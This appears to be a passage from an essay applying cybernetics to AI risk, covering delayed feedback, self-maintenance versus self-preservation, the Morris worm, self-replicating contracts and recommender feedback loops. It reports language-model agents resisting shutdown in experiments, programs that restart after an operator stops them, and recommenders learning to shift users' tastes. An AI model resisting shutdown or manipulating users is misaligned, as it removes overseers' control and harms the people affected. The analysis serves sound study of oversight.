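Without delay, the error falls below a hundredth of a degree by the third step. The delay makes the swings grow by a factor of √1.2, or nearly 10%, per step. At step 2 the room is already slightly too cold, but the controller is still responding to step 1, when the room was one degree too warm. It cools the room by another 1.2 degrees, so the late negative feedback increases the error.

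Rosenblueth and colleagues described this failure in a machine that chases a moving light. It overshoots, turns back too hard and overshoots further, until it misses the light. They compared the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

A weaker correction avoids the problem. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, cite an exact condition for a delayed loop to be free of forced oscillation. With a delay of d steps, it is

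k ≤ d^d / (d+1)^(d+1),

which is 1/4 for one step and 4/27, or about 0.15, for two. Weak corrections have their own cost, though. If the house loses c degrees at every step, the room settles c/k degrees below the target, where the correction just balances the loss. With k at 1/4 and a loss of half a degree per step, the room stays two degrees too cold. Engineers usually remove a gap like this with an integral term, as FBSwiki explains, which responds to the error accumulated over time.

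The equations simplify real heating. Most household thermostats only switch the furnace on and off, and a furnace has a maximum output, so the swings would stop growing at some point. But both controllers use the same rule with the same value of k, so any test of the controller alone would give them the same score. Boulding's scale doesn't separate them either, since both loops are at level three. The danger depends on the combination of correction strength and delay, which neither the test nor the scale measures.

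Ullrich and colleagues observe that recent work on AI often uses "stability" to mean that a model's performance survives a change in the data, whereas control engineers use it to describe how a system behaves over time. A model could be stable in the first sense and still be part of a loop that swings out of control.

Level three at least suggests some safeguards. An engineer can shorten the delay, weaken the correction or limit how far and how fast the controller may act. According to Reynolds, process manufacturers have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with such limits on every adjustment.

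### The loop depends on the boundary

A thermostat lying on a workbench still turns a temperature into a command, but the command no longer affects the temperature, so the device is a mechanism, at level two. The room and its furnace are also a mechanism, since they get warmer when fuel burns and do nothing to correct the result. If an electrician connects the thermostat to the furnace, the whole system is at level three. Neither part has changed, but together they form a feedback loop, which is a relation between the parts and can't be found by examining each one separately.

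If the system's boundary also includes the person who sets the dial, there is a second feedback loop. She feels cold, turns the dial up to 22 and waits to see whether that is better. The target, which came from outside the smaller system, now changes inside the larger one. Boulding put human beings at level seven, so grading the larger system by its highest part would move the central heating from level three to level seven.

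Loops can also close by accident. Ashby imagines a machine with a lamp of varying brightness and a photocell, which are not connected at first. If somebody then puts up a mirror that reflects the lamp's light onto the photocell, the machine may behave quite differently, although nobody has touched it.

Two separate programs can also form a closed loop. Suppose one bookseller's program always sets its price 5% below a rival's, while the rival's program always sets its price 20% above the first one's. Each program only reads the other's price and multiplies it, but together they raise the price by 14% a round (0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14). After twenty rounds, the book costs nearly fourteen times as much. This is not feedback control, because neither program has a target price. Like compound interest, the loop is at level two on Boulding's scale.

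An assessor can look for feedback loops without understanding how a system works inside. Ashby's test for whether one thing affects another is to change the first, keep everything else fixed and watch the second, as people do when they look for the right light switch in a strange room. To test for a loop, the assessor changes the system's output and checks whether this changes its later input. Ashby also distinguished immediate effects from "ultimate" ones. Ultimate effects pass through a chain of other things and take longer to appear, so a one-hour test will miss a loop that takes a month to close.

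On the other hand, an assessor who looked long enough would find a loop almost everywhere. Worley accepts that no real system is completely open-loop, because nobody can fully isolate its inputs from its outputs in the physical world. The returning effect matters only if it is strong enough to change the system's behaviour. To agree on a level, two assessors would therefore also have to state the boundary and the period they used, for example "level three, with the room, over one day".

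### Who sets the target

Someone has to choose a feedback controller's target. Ashby assumes throughout his book that outside considerations have already set it, as when one customer wants a hot room for incubating and another wants a cold room for refrigeration. He then shows that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control of the outcome, because it cancels every other influence. Improving a thermostat therefore gives the person with access to the dial more control over the temperature. The system is at level three whether that person is the tenant or the landlord.

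Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that some machines, such as the torpedo in their example, were "intrinsically purposeful". A gun is not, because someone can fire it at random just as well as at a target, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works.

Taylor objected to this in 1950, beginning with the definitions. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, he pointed out, then a perfectly still object is behaving whenever something moves nearby. He also doubted that anybody could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a stone rolls down a hill and stops at the bottom, for example, an observer who calls the bottom its goal has only renamed the place where it stopped.

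Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In a passage that Cziko quotes, they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or sensors and controls were steering. They evidently thought it would make none. In a rejoinder, Taylor conceded that he should have given his own account of purpose, and offered one based on belief and desire.

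For predicting harm, Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to be right. The man has the same reason to get off the road in both cases, and he can expect the car to turn when he does. Taylor's difficulty still arises when somebody has to find out what the target is. Even a thermostat's dial does not fully identify its target. The thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, and the room stays warm only because the two temperatures normally agree. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the furnace stays off and the room gets cold.

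The candle experiment shows this without reference to anybody's purposes, which partly answers Taylor, but an experimenter still has to think of using a candle. A trained neural network has no dial showing its target, and several different targets might fit everything it has done so far.

### Too few responses

By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller with the right target and no delay can still fail if it has too few different actions available. Suppose the weather can make a room one degree too cold, one degree too warm, or neither, and the thermostat can only add one degree of heat or do nothing. The thermostat can correct the cold, but when the weather makes the room too warm, the best it can do is leave the room one degree above the target.

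| Weather | Add heat | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | −1 |
| Mild | +1 | 0 |
| Hot | +2 | +1 |

The thermostat can deal with cold and mild weather, but neither response gives an error of zero in hot weather. Ashby proved a general limit for tables in which no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

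Here the right-hand side is 3/2, so there must be at least two outcomes, and one of them must be wrong. A smarter thermostat would do no better, because the limit depends on the number of responses, not on how well the controller chooses among them. An air conditioner would solve the problem by adding a third response.

The law also limits how much a controller can achieve with the information it receives. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million that full control would require. A person who supervises many AI agents by reading their logs may be in much the same position.

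Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticises the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Some disturbances die out without any response, as when thick walls absorb a brief frost. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

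Someone supervising an AI agent may not need a separate response to everything it might do either. If the only outcomes that matter are harm and no harm, a stop button could be enough, provided the warning arrives in time for someone to press it.

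## Self-maintenance and how it differs from self-preservation

A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years, but it does nothing to maintain itself. When its battery runs down, it stops until somebody replaces the battery. A system at Boulding's fourth level does some of its own maintenance by taking in matter, energy or other resources and using them to keep its organisation going. This makes it a self-maintaining open system. "Open" refers to the intake of resources, not to open loops or open-weight models.

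Self-maintenance is when a system produces, repairs or secures what it needs to keep existing. It differs from holding a variable steady, resisting shutdown, copying oneself and improving oneself, though people easily confuse them. A system can do any one of these five things while doing little or none of the others.

A thermostat only holds a variable steady, whereas a candle flame is close to a pure case of self-maintenance. The flame's heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. The flame does not resist being blown out, get better at burning, or light a second candle unless somebody holds one to it. There may be no perfectly pure case, because anything that maintains itself has to keep something within limits. The flame, for example, must stay hot enough to burn, although it has no target temperature and takes no measurements.

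Self-preservation here means behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses a system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. A program that ignores the operating system's signal to quit shows self-preservation, even if it does nothing else. Some language-model agents have also resisted shutdown in experiments, while people continued to supply their electricity and computers. An agent with almost any goal could have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. An agent could also maintain itself without showing self-preservation. For example, it might pay the rent on its own server every month but still stop at once when its operator tells it to.

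Self-replication means making working copies of oneself. Programmers sometimes write, as a puzzle, a short program whose only output is its own source code. It copies itself and then ends. A mule, by contrast, keeps itself alive for decades but is almost always sterile.

A chess program that trains by playing against itself improves itself, but people keep its computers running. In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) review what language models have in common with artificial life, the field that studies and builds lifelike systems. They describe agents that criticise and revise their own output, or train further on data they generated, which sometimes makes them worse. Nisioti and colleagues discuss this self-improvement separately from self-sustainability, which they say researchers often consider out of reach for digital agents.

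### What a system has to keep up

Most things that last need no upkeep. A rock would last just as well in a sealed box, but a flame would go out. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) bases its account of self-maintenance on this difference. An atom is stable because only a strong enough blow can disrupt it. A flame exists only while something keeps it far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state a system settles into when nothing drives it.

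Something entirely outside a system may maintain the conditions it needs to persist. Bickhard's example is a vat of chemicals that electric pumps top up from a reservoir. A flame, by contrast, helps maintain the conditions it needs, and Bickhard calls such systems "self-maintenant". On this account, a stored file of model weights resembles a rock, which needs no upkeep. A running model has so far mostly resembled the vat, because people do the upkeep.

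A candle flame has only one way of keeping itself going, so it dies when the wax runs out. A bacterium has at least two. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops and tumbles before swimming again. Switching between the two keeps it self-maintaining when its surroundings change, which Bickhard calls "recursive" self-maintenance. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, he adds that switching requires a way to tell conditions apart and machinery that outlasts each switch. The flame and the bacterium are therefore both self-maintaining, but only the bacterium also uses feedback.

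In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set a stricter standard, under which a system must produce its own parts. They define an autopoietic ("self-producing") machine as a network of processes that produces components. Through their interactions, these components must keep regenerating the network that produced them. They must also make the machine a distinct unit by marking out where in space the network exists. In a cell, for example, enzymes drive the reactions that make more enzymes and the cell's membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that the reactions can continue.

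A car contains many processes, but it fails this definition because a factory makes its parts. A crystal also fails, because a fixed arrangement of parts defines it, rather than a process of production. Maturana and Varela classify autopoietic machines as homeostatic, meaning that they hold some variable constant, as a thermostat does. Here the variable is the machine's own organisation, which stays the same while its components are replaced.

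A candle flame meets Bickhard's criterion for self-maintenance but presumably not Maturana and Varela's criterion for autopoiesis, since it doesn't make its own wax or wick. Boulding's fourth level includes flames, so that level is closer to Bickhard's idea than to autopoiesis.

Bickhard argues that the autopoietic definition wrongly concentrates on a system's internal production and leaves out its surroundings, although no cell could produce anything without energy from outside. The definition is also all-or-nothing, which leaves no obvious room for an organism that learns or adapts. Bickhard quotes a later definition from the cognitive scientists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, which allows that outside conditions may be necessary. Bickhard finds even this too weak, because a living system consists of the processes that maintain those conditions, rather than merely depending on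 them. Bich and Arnellos are more conciliatory in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*. They think that in most cases the original theory need not conflict with what its critics want to add, including adaptive interaction and thermodynamics.

Closure of constraints, an account Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio published in 2015, partly reconciles the two sides. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes, as a blood vessel channels blood. An animal is open in that food, oxygen and heat pass through it, but its constraints depend on one another. The heart drives blood through the vessels, and the vessels bring the heart the oxygen it needs. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other for its existence and at least one other depends on it. Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, adds that the parts must together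 help determine the conditions under which the whole can exist.

Closure is a stronger condition than feedback. A thermostat and a furnace affect each other, but neither makes or repairs the other, so the system they form has feedback but no closure.

### Who draws the boundary

According to Maturana and Varela, an autopoietic machine produces its own boundary. They call every other machine "allopoietic", meaning that it produces something other than itself, and hold that its boundary depends on who is describing the machine.

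Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use this point in *Defining Agency* to decide what should count as an agent. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people give an artefact its identity, whereas an organism owns its identity. They argue that some systems must define themselves, because if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

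This is their individuality condition, and they add two more. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be, at least sometimes, the active source of its interactions with its surroundings. Normativity requires that its activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. For example, a bacterium can fail to find sugar and will die if it keeps failing, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

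Test cases show that the three conditions are distinct. A gas in a container has no individuality, because the container holds it together. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the active source of their tremors, but no norm governs the tremors. When a mother cat warms her kitten, one of the kitten's own norms is satisfied, but the mother is the active source of the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

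Asymmetry was the hardest of the three to define. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining it by whether the agent or its surroundings supply the energy, but a gliding bird is surely acting even though the wind carries it. They also considered statistical measures of cause and effect, but these would not easily distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity dominates both descents. They settled on a weaker requirement, that the agent can at times change how it interacts with its surroundings, as the diver does by jumping.

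Bickhard doubts that self-maintaining systems always form individuals. He asks whether there is any fact about how many plants are in a field of crabgrass, which spreads by runners, some living, some decaying and some already gone. An assessor would have much the same trouble deciding how many systems to count if a company ran a thousand copies of one agent with shared weights and partly shared memory.

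### Whether software could qualify

Maturana and Varela held that a machine's organisation is independent of what its parts are made of, so their definition does not restrict autopoiesis to carbon chemistry. But they also held that any autopoietic physical system would be alive. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. They regard the attribution of simpler kinds of self-determination to self-organising physical systems as controversial too. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow for agents that are not alive.

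van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that agency should not depend on self-maintenance in the first place. What matters in their model is whether a system's actions trace back to what it has learned and experienced as an individual. They conclude that a single-celled organism regulates itself without being an agent in this sense, because its reactions seem to depend on its kind and not on its own past. Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium as their standard example of an agent, so the two definitions disagree about the simplest case there is.

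Whether an AI system counts as self-maintaining depends largely on whether buying what it needs qualifies. Suppose an agent earns money and rents the server it runs on. It makes none of its own chips, so it fails the test of autopoiesis and almost certainly that of closure. It could pass on Bickhard's account, since its activity helps maintain the conditions it needs. His account also seems more useful for judging risk, because an agent that can pay for its own server may keep running after its operator has lost interest in it, even if others made the chips. The drawback is that this broader account makes self-maintenance a matter of degree, so an assessor needs some way to measure it.

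### Measuring persistence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose measuring how much worse a system becomes at continuing to exist when its information about its surroundings is disturbed. The measure works, in principle, for any physical system.

Their example is a bird that hides food in a forest and remembers where. Suppose many such birds are each moved to a random forest. The birds and the forests are as healthy as before, but the memories no longer match the hiding places, and after a year more of the birds will have died than if they had stayed. Rocks moved between fields in the same way crumble no faster. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will also be much the same an hour later, although it is far from equilibrium and needs a constant flow of energy. Information about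 its surroundings helps keep the bird alive, but such information does very little to preserve the rock or the hurricane.

To put a number on this, the analyst chooses a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at a later time τ. The value of the information is then

ΔV = V(normal) − V(scrambled),

with both terms taken at time τ. The difference can be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better with no information at all.

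Much of the information a system has may be irrelevant to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with one bit of information about which of two places contains its food, and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect it. An analyst could scramble different parts of this information separately and find that only one of the 1,001 bits matters for survival. They call the part that matters semantic information.

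For V they use the negative of the system's entropy,

V = Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. This is high when the system is almost sure to be in one of a few states. Living things need to be, because so few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate that they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to one. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and it can't tell a human from a rhinoceros, since both have it. The alternative they mention is simply the probability that the system is still in a "viability set", the states in which it can go on maintaining itself. Nobody can list those states for a bacterium. For software it is much easier, because an assessor can decide that the agent survives if, say, it is still running with its memory intact.

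This example applies that second measure to an AI agent, with invented numbers. The agent clears its disk when the disk is full, restarts parts that crash and renews its server rental. People replace broken hardware and put money into its account. Normally the agent's chance of surviving for 30 days is 0.9. The chance falls to 0.2 if its own upkeep is disabled and to 0.1 if human upkeep is removed.

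The fall from 0.9 to 0.2 shows that the agent's survival depends heavily on its own activity, so it maintains itself to a considerable extent. The server-renting script also acquires resources, but it would run just as long without them, so the same test would show no fall.

The fall from 0.9 to 0.1 shows that the agent also depends heavily on people and would probably not last a month without them. If the chance had stayed at 0.85, an overseer would have much more reason to worry, because withdrawing support would no longer be a reliable way to stop the agent.

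These two drops, 0.7 and 0.8, add up to more than the 0.9 chance of survival with both kinds of upkeep, so they can't be the agent's and people's shares of the work. They overlap because the agent usually needs both kinds to survive. A fourth trial, with neither kind, would show this more clearly. If the chance of survival were then 0.05, the agent's own upkeep would add 0.7 when people were helping but only 0.05 when they were not.

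The chance of survival also depends on the length of the period. If the agent's daily risk of failing were constant, the 30-day figures would imply these chances of survival over other periods.

| Condition | 1 day | 30 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.996 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Own upkeep disabled | 0.948 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| Human upkeep removed | 0.926 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Disabling the agent's upkeep lowers its chance of survival by about 0.05 over a day, 0.7 over a month and 0.28 over a year. A one-day test would make upkeep look almost irrelevant to survival, and a one-year test would understate its effect because the agent usually fails by then even with upkeep.

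Switching off an activity is a cruder intervention than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's. An assessor could follow their method more closely by leaving the upkeep running but feeding the agent another agent's disk readings and bills. A sharp fall in survival would mean the agent had been using information about its own situation, as the bacterium does. If survival stayed at 0.9, the upkeep would be a fixed routine, more like the flame's.

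None of these trials measures self-preservation, because nobody in them tries to stop the agent. An assessor would have to give it a stop command and see whether it obeys, since an agent with these figures might obey every time or never.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the analyst chooses the viability function, the boundary, the period and the starting conditions. They hope that facts about nature might eventually determine some of these choices. There is less reason to hope for this with software, because whether an agent "survives" an update to its weights depends largely on what the assessor cares about.

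### A virus and a server that restarts itself

Outside a cell, a virus particle is inactive and lasts, like a rock, until heat or sunlight damages it. Inside a cell, the cell's machinery builds the copies, so the virus replicates without maintaining itself. Boulding suggested that self-reproduction might be more primitive than the open system, and that genes and viruses might reproduce themselves without being open systems.

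Whether this makes a virus alive depends on the theory. Nisioti and colleagues contrast an evolutionary view of life, which requires multiplication, variation and heredity, with the autopoietic view, which requires that an individual can maintain itself. A virus meets only the evolutionary criteria. Whether it counts as alive is a separate question from how dangerous it is, since influenza causes the same fever on either view.

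Many companies run a small "watchdog" program that checks every few seconds whether their web server is working and restarts it if it has crashed. If the system boundary includes both programs, this is an unusual case of feedback control, because the system is keeping itself running. This self-maintenance is very limited. The watchdog can only restart a crashed server, so it can't fix a dead power supply, and nothing restarts the watchdog if it crashes.

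An engineer can write two programs that each restart the other. Because each depends on the other to keep running, the pair has a small part of what Montévil and Mossio call closure of constraints. The programs need only a few lines of code and no intelligence. But they don't produce the stored files they start from or the computer they run on.

The pair also shows how easily self-maintenance turns into self-preservation. If an operator stops one of the programs, it starts again a few seconds later, just as it would after a crash. Ordinary service managers avoid this by restarting programs that have crashed but not those that somebody has deliberately stopped. This keeps the operator in charge and maintains the programs equally well.

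### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread by itself between computers on the early internet. It destroyed no files, but copies piled up on the same machines and used so much processing time that many became too slow to use. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it reached about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet.

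Morris had tried to limit the copying. Each arriving copy checked whether the machine already had one, but Morris made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven, in case administrators learned to fake the answer. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 explained that he had underestimated how often machines would be checked. The check was a form of negative feedback on the number of copies, but the exception made it far too weak.

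The court also noted that a copy was destroyed whenever someone shut down its computer, typically every week or two. A single copy therefore did almost nothing to maintain itself. It replicated, and it took some steps to avoid notice, which is a mild form of self-preservation.

The answer changes if we draw the boundary around the whole population of copies. Restarts kept removing copies and new ones kept replacing them, much as a body replaces its cells. Without further copying, ordinary restarts would have wiped out the population within a few weeks, so it maintained itself by the persistence test. It doesn't satisfy the stricter accounts, because a running copy didn't depend on the others to keep running. Administrators removed most of the population within days.

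The worm had no general knowledge, learned nothing, and would have scored about zero on a capability test designed for AI models. It still came close to the fourth level, at least with the wider boundary, because the network supplied nearly everything it needed, namely thousands of similar computers that were switched on and connected.

### A contract that earns money

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a program designed to earn its resources, unlike the worm, which took them without permission. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement, and it can also run programs called smart contracts. Running one costs Ether, Ethereum's currency, which Masumori and colleagues compare to energy.

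Masumori and colleagues' smart contract draws a branching, coloured figure from a short string of numbers that serves as its genome, then sells digital certificates of ownership for the picture. When it has earned enough Ether, it copies itself with small random changes, so the copy draws a different figure. Contracts whose pictures people like earn more and leave more descendants. In 2022 they ran the system on Rinkeby, a test version of Ethereum, where the family grew to 225 contracts.

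The contract can't start anything on its own, because on Ethereum every chain of events has to begin with an outside account. To get round this, Masumori and colleagues arranged for anyone who calls the contract's function at the right moment to get back more than the call cost. The caller controls only when the contract runs, and the contract's own program determines what it does. Masumori and colleagues say that once they have released the contract, they are on an equal footing with it, and that third parties can sell it services just as they do.

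In some respects this system is closer to a living thing than the worm was, because it earns its own income and spends it on copies of itself. But it depends on people at every step, since they must buy the pictures, make the calls and run the network. A blockchain is unstoppable, as Masumori and colleagues call it, only while enough people have an incentive to keep it running, and Rinkeby has since closed.

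Ether differs from an animal's energy supply in that a contract that runs out of it becomes inactive but does not die. Ethereum charged for running a contract but not for keeping it stored, so a contract with no money could wait for years and start again when somebody sent it some. Its earnings pay only for activity and offspring. By the persistence test, preventing it from selling pictures would not shorten its life, unless the assessor counts only active contracts as surviving. The contract is therefore a better example of self-replication than of self-maintenance.

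A more recent agent, described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026), adds the missing cost. Built for a test version of another blockchain, Solana, it pays a fee on every cycle and can continue only while its account is above zero. Its neural network has 416 weights. In the main trial it ran for 2.36 days, and its host computer had to resume it twice. The work covers only how the agent spends funds, not how it might obtain them, and whoever runs the host can still halt or seize the agent.

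The contract can earn money but doesn't need to, while Suzuki's agent has to pay but has no income. A system that combined the two would have to earn money to keep running, and it might need very little intelligence as long as people kept buying its pictures.

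## Recommender systems and loops that run through people

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. On a social media service, a ranking model predicts how likely a user is to click on, share or linger over each available post, and the service puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top of the feed. The service records the user's reactions, engineers retrain the model on these records, and the retrained model ranks the next posts. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

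The ranking model alone is a mechanism, at Boulding's second level. It turns a user's history and a list of posts into scores, and producing the scores doesn't change it. If the system boundary also includes the users and the retraining, the system is a closed loop, because what the service showed people last month affects the data it trains on this month. The loop would stay partly closed even without retraining. A recommender usually takes the user's recent clicks as input, so even a model with fixed weights responds to the effects of its earlier choices.

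### Control or self-reinforcement

Whether this loop counts as feedback control depends on the target. Training has one, since it compares predicted reactions with actual ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In that sense the service is at level three, with prediction error in place of the thermostat's temperature error. The company also wants more engagement, but this aim has no set value like the thermostat's 20 degrees, since companies rarely choose a level of engagement at which to stop.

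Users' interests can drift because nothing in the loop compares them with a target. If someone clicks on a few football clips, the service shows more of them, and the person grows fonder of football and clicks more often. The service can therefore control its prediction error while users' interests reinforce themselves. An assessor who wrote only "level three" would miss this.

Clicks may also be a poor measure of what users want, much as a thermostat's reading can differ from the room's actual temperature. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feeds of 715 American users, describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. When Milli and colleagues asked users which tweets they wanted to see, the users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm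 had picked for them.

### When a model changes its own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations shape preferences in a similar way.

Let θ stand for the model's adjustable values and D(θ) for the data that people generate while the model is in use. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Repeated retraining fits a new model to the data that the old one produced:

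θ(next) = the value of θ′ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ),

where the loss measures how bad the predictions are. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly people respond, so if θ moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε units. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how tightly the data constrain the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks when this factor is below one.

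Suppose a user would watch one hour of football clips a week without any recommendations. Each hour that the model predicts leads the service to recommend enough clips to add ε hours. If the model predicts θ, the user watches 1 + εθ hours, and retraining makes that the new prediction:

θ(next) = 1 + ε·θ.

With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. If the model starts by predicting zero, its predictions in hours a week after each retraining are as follows.

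| ε | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 6.51 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 25.96 | no limit |

For ε below one, the predictions approach 1/(1 − ε) hours. When ε is 0.5, this is two hours, twice what the user would watch without feedback. When ε is one, each retraining adds another hour, and when it is above one, each addition is larger than the last. Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation to show that retraining can fail once ε reaches γ/β. A real user has limited hours in the week, so the growth would eventually stop.

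At ε = 0.5, the final model predicts two hours of viewing and the user watches two hours. An engineer who tested the model's accuracy would find no error, even though the recommendations cause half of the viewing. The model looked less accurate earlier, when it predicted one hour and the user watched an hour and a half. The engineer could detect the feedback with Ashby's test, by changing the recommendations and measuring whether viewing time changed.

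People can also react against a prediction. If drivers see a forecast of a clear road, they all go out and cause a jam, but if the forecast is for a jam, they stay at home and the road is clear. In an example of this kind in *Performative Prediction*, retraining alternates between two forecasts forever. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the equation above, ε = −1.2 produces swings that grow by 20% a round. If the engineers train on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, the swings shrink by more than a fifth each round. In the runaway case, ε = 1.2, the same change only slows the growth from 20% a round to about 13%.

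Retraining that settles down doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Performative Prediction* shows that stable models are close to the best ones when the response is weak enough and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining settles on the worst possible model. For example, suppose using θ moves the data to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Retraining treats z as fixed and chooses θ = z, so every round multiplies θ by 0.75 and it approaches zero. But the loss from actually using θ is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −θ²/4, which is highest at zero.

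These results apply only loosely to real recommenders because the loss of a large neural network generally lacks the bowl shape that the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a model's predictions instead of its weights, which suits a feed because users react to what they see. The original theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption would fail if a feed's effects on people outlasted the feed.

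### The incentive to change users

In the football example, each round of retraining only fits the latest data, and the change in the user's habits is a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would exploit such side effects. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes.

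In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn that behaviour. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for making a user more predictable next month.

Krueger and colleagues tested this protection with a simple game. In each round an agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by one point in the next, so an agent that learns only from its immediate reward should defect. With ordinary training, nearly all the agents defected.

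The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Agents that cooperated regularly scored higher because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copied them.

They also simulated a news service in which showing an article raised interest in its topic and dissatisfied users left. The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate but also made the users change faster. One remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of its environment, so that another learner benefited from its influence. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

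A company that tries several ranking models for a month and keeps the one that retains the most users is arguably running an outer loop of this kind. That loop could select for influence over users even if each model learned only from immediate clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to compare a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The users started with similar tastes, but certain other tastes would have made their choices less random and so allowed more engagement. The long-run recommender moved users strongly towards those tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-run one.

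Carroll and colleagues then judged the chosen items by users' initial tastes. The long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the short-run one 1.99. When the researchers retrained the long-run recommender with penalties for changing users' tastes, its score rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. The short-run recommender also changed users' tastes, but less, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

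The researchers had set up the simulation so that changing users would be rewarded. They wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Field experiments have since measured some effects of feeds on people, but they don't establish whether any ranking model has learned to change its users because doing so raises its score. That would require evidence about why the model selects its posts, as well as how those posts affect users.

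### Experiments on real feeds

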